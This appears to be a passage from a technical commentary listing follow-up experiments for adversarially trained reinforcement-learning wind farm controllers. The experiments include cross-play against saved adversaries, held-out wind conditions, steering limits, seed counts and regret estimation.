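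1. Play every saved adversary against every finalist. With 30 adversaries, four controllers and five wind episodes, this takes 600 episodes and no training. If any cell in the arms-race controller's row is below +7.9%, the published worst case is too high.
2. Repeat the lowest cells with many more wind conditions, including some that played no part in choosing the controllers, and publish the score for each condition. Fifty conditions would be enough to reveal most common failures.
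3. Limit how far every learned controller can turn the turbines, or give it the conventional controller's protection, and fill in the matrix again. If the noise-trained controller then stays near 0, most of its loss came from the missing safeguard.
4. Freeze the arms-race controller and train new adversaries against it from several random starts and with different settings. Give the conventional controller and the other finalists the same number of new adversaries.
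5. Train more controllers with random noise, making sure that the noise covers the full range open to the adversary. It should include errors that last a whole episode and power readings that drop to zero. This would test whether the controller failed because its training noise was random or because it had never seen readings so far from the truth.
6. Repeat all three schemes with new seeds, choosing each run's controller by its worst case against one group of adversaries and reporting its scores against another. If worst cases vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, about four seeds per scheme would usually reveal a difference of 40 points. A difference of 10 points would take 64.

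The last item would take by far the most computation, though the pretraining method in the companion paper might reduce the amount. The researchers first had the controller imitate a conventional optimiser, which brought its starting performance close to that of the unsteered farm. Controllers with and without pretraining reached similar performance within 250,000 simulated steps, so pretraining helped mainly early in training. Nobody has yet shown that it would help against an adversary, and if every seed began by imitating the same optimiser, the controllers might share its weaknesses.

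To find out whether any scheme had converged, researchers would also have to estimate its full-game regret. They would do this by training new controllers against the equilibrium mixture of its saved adversaries, and new adversaries against the equilibrium mixture of its saved controllers.
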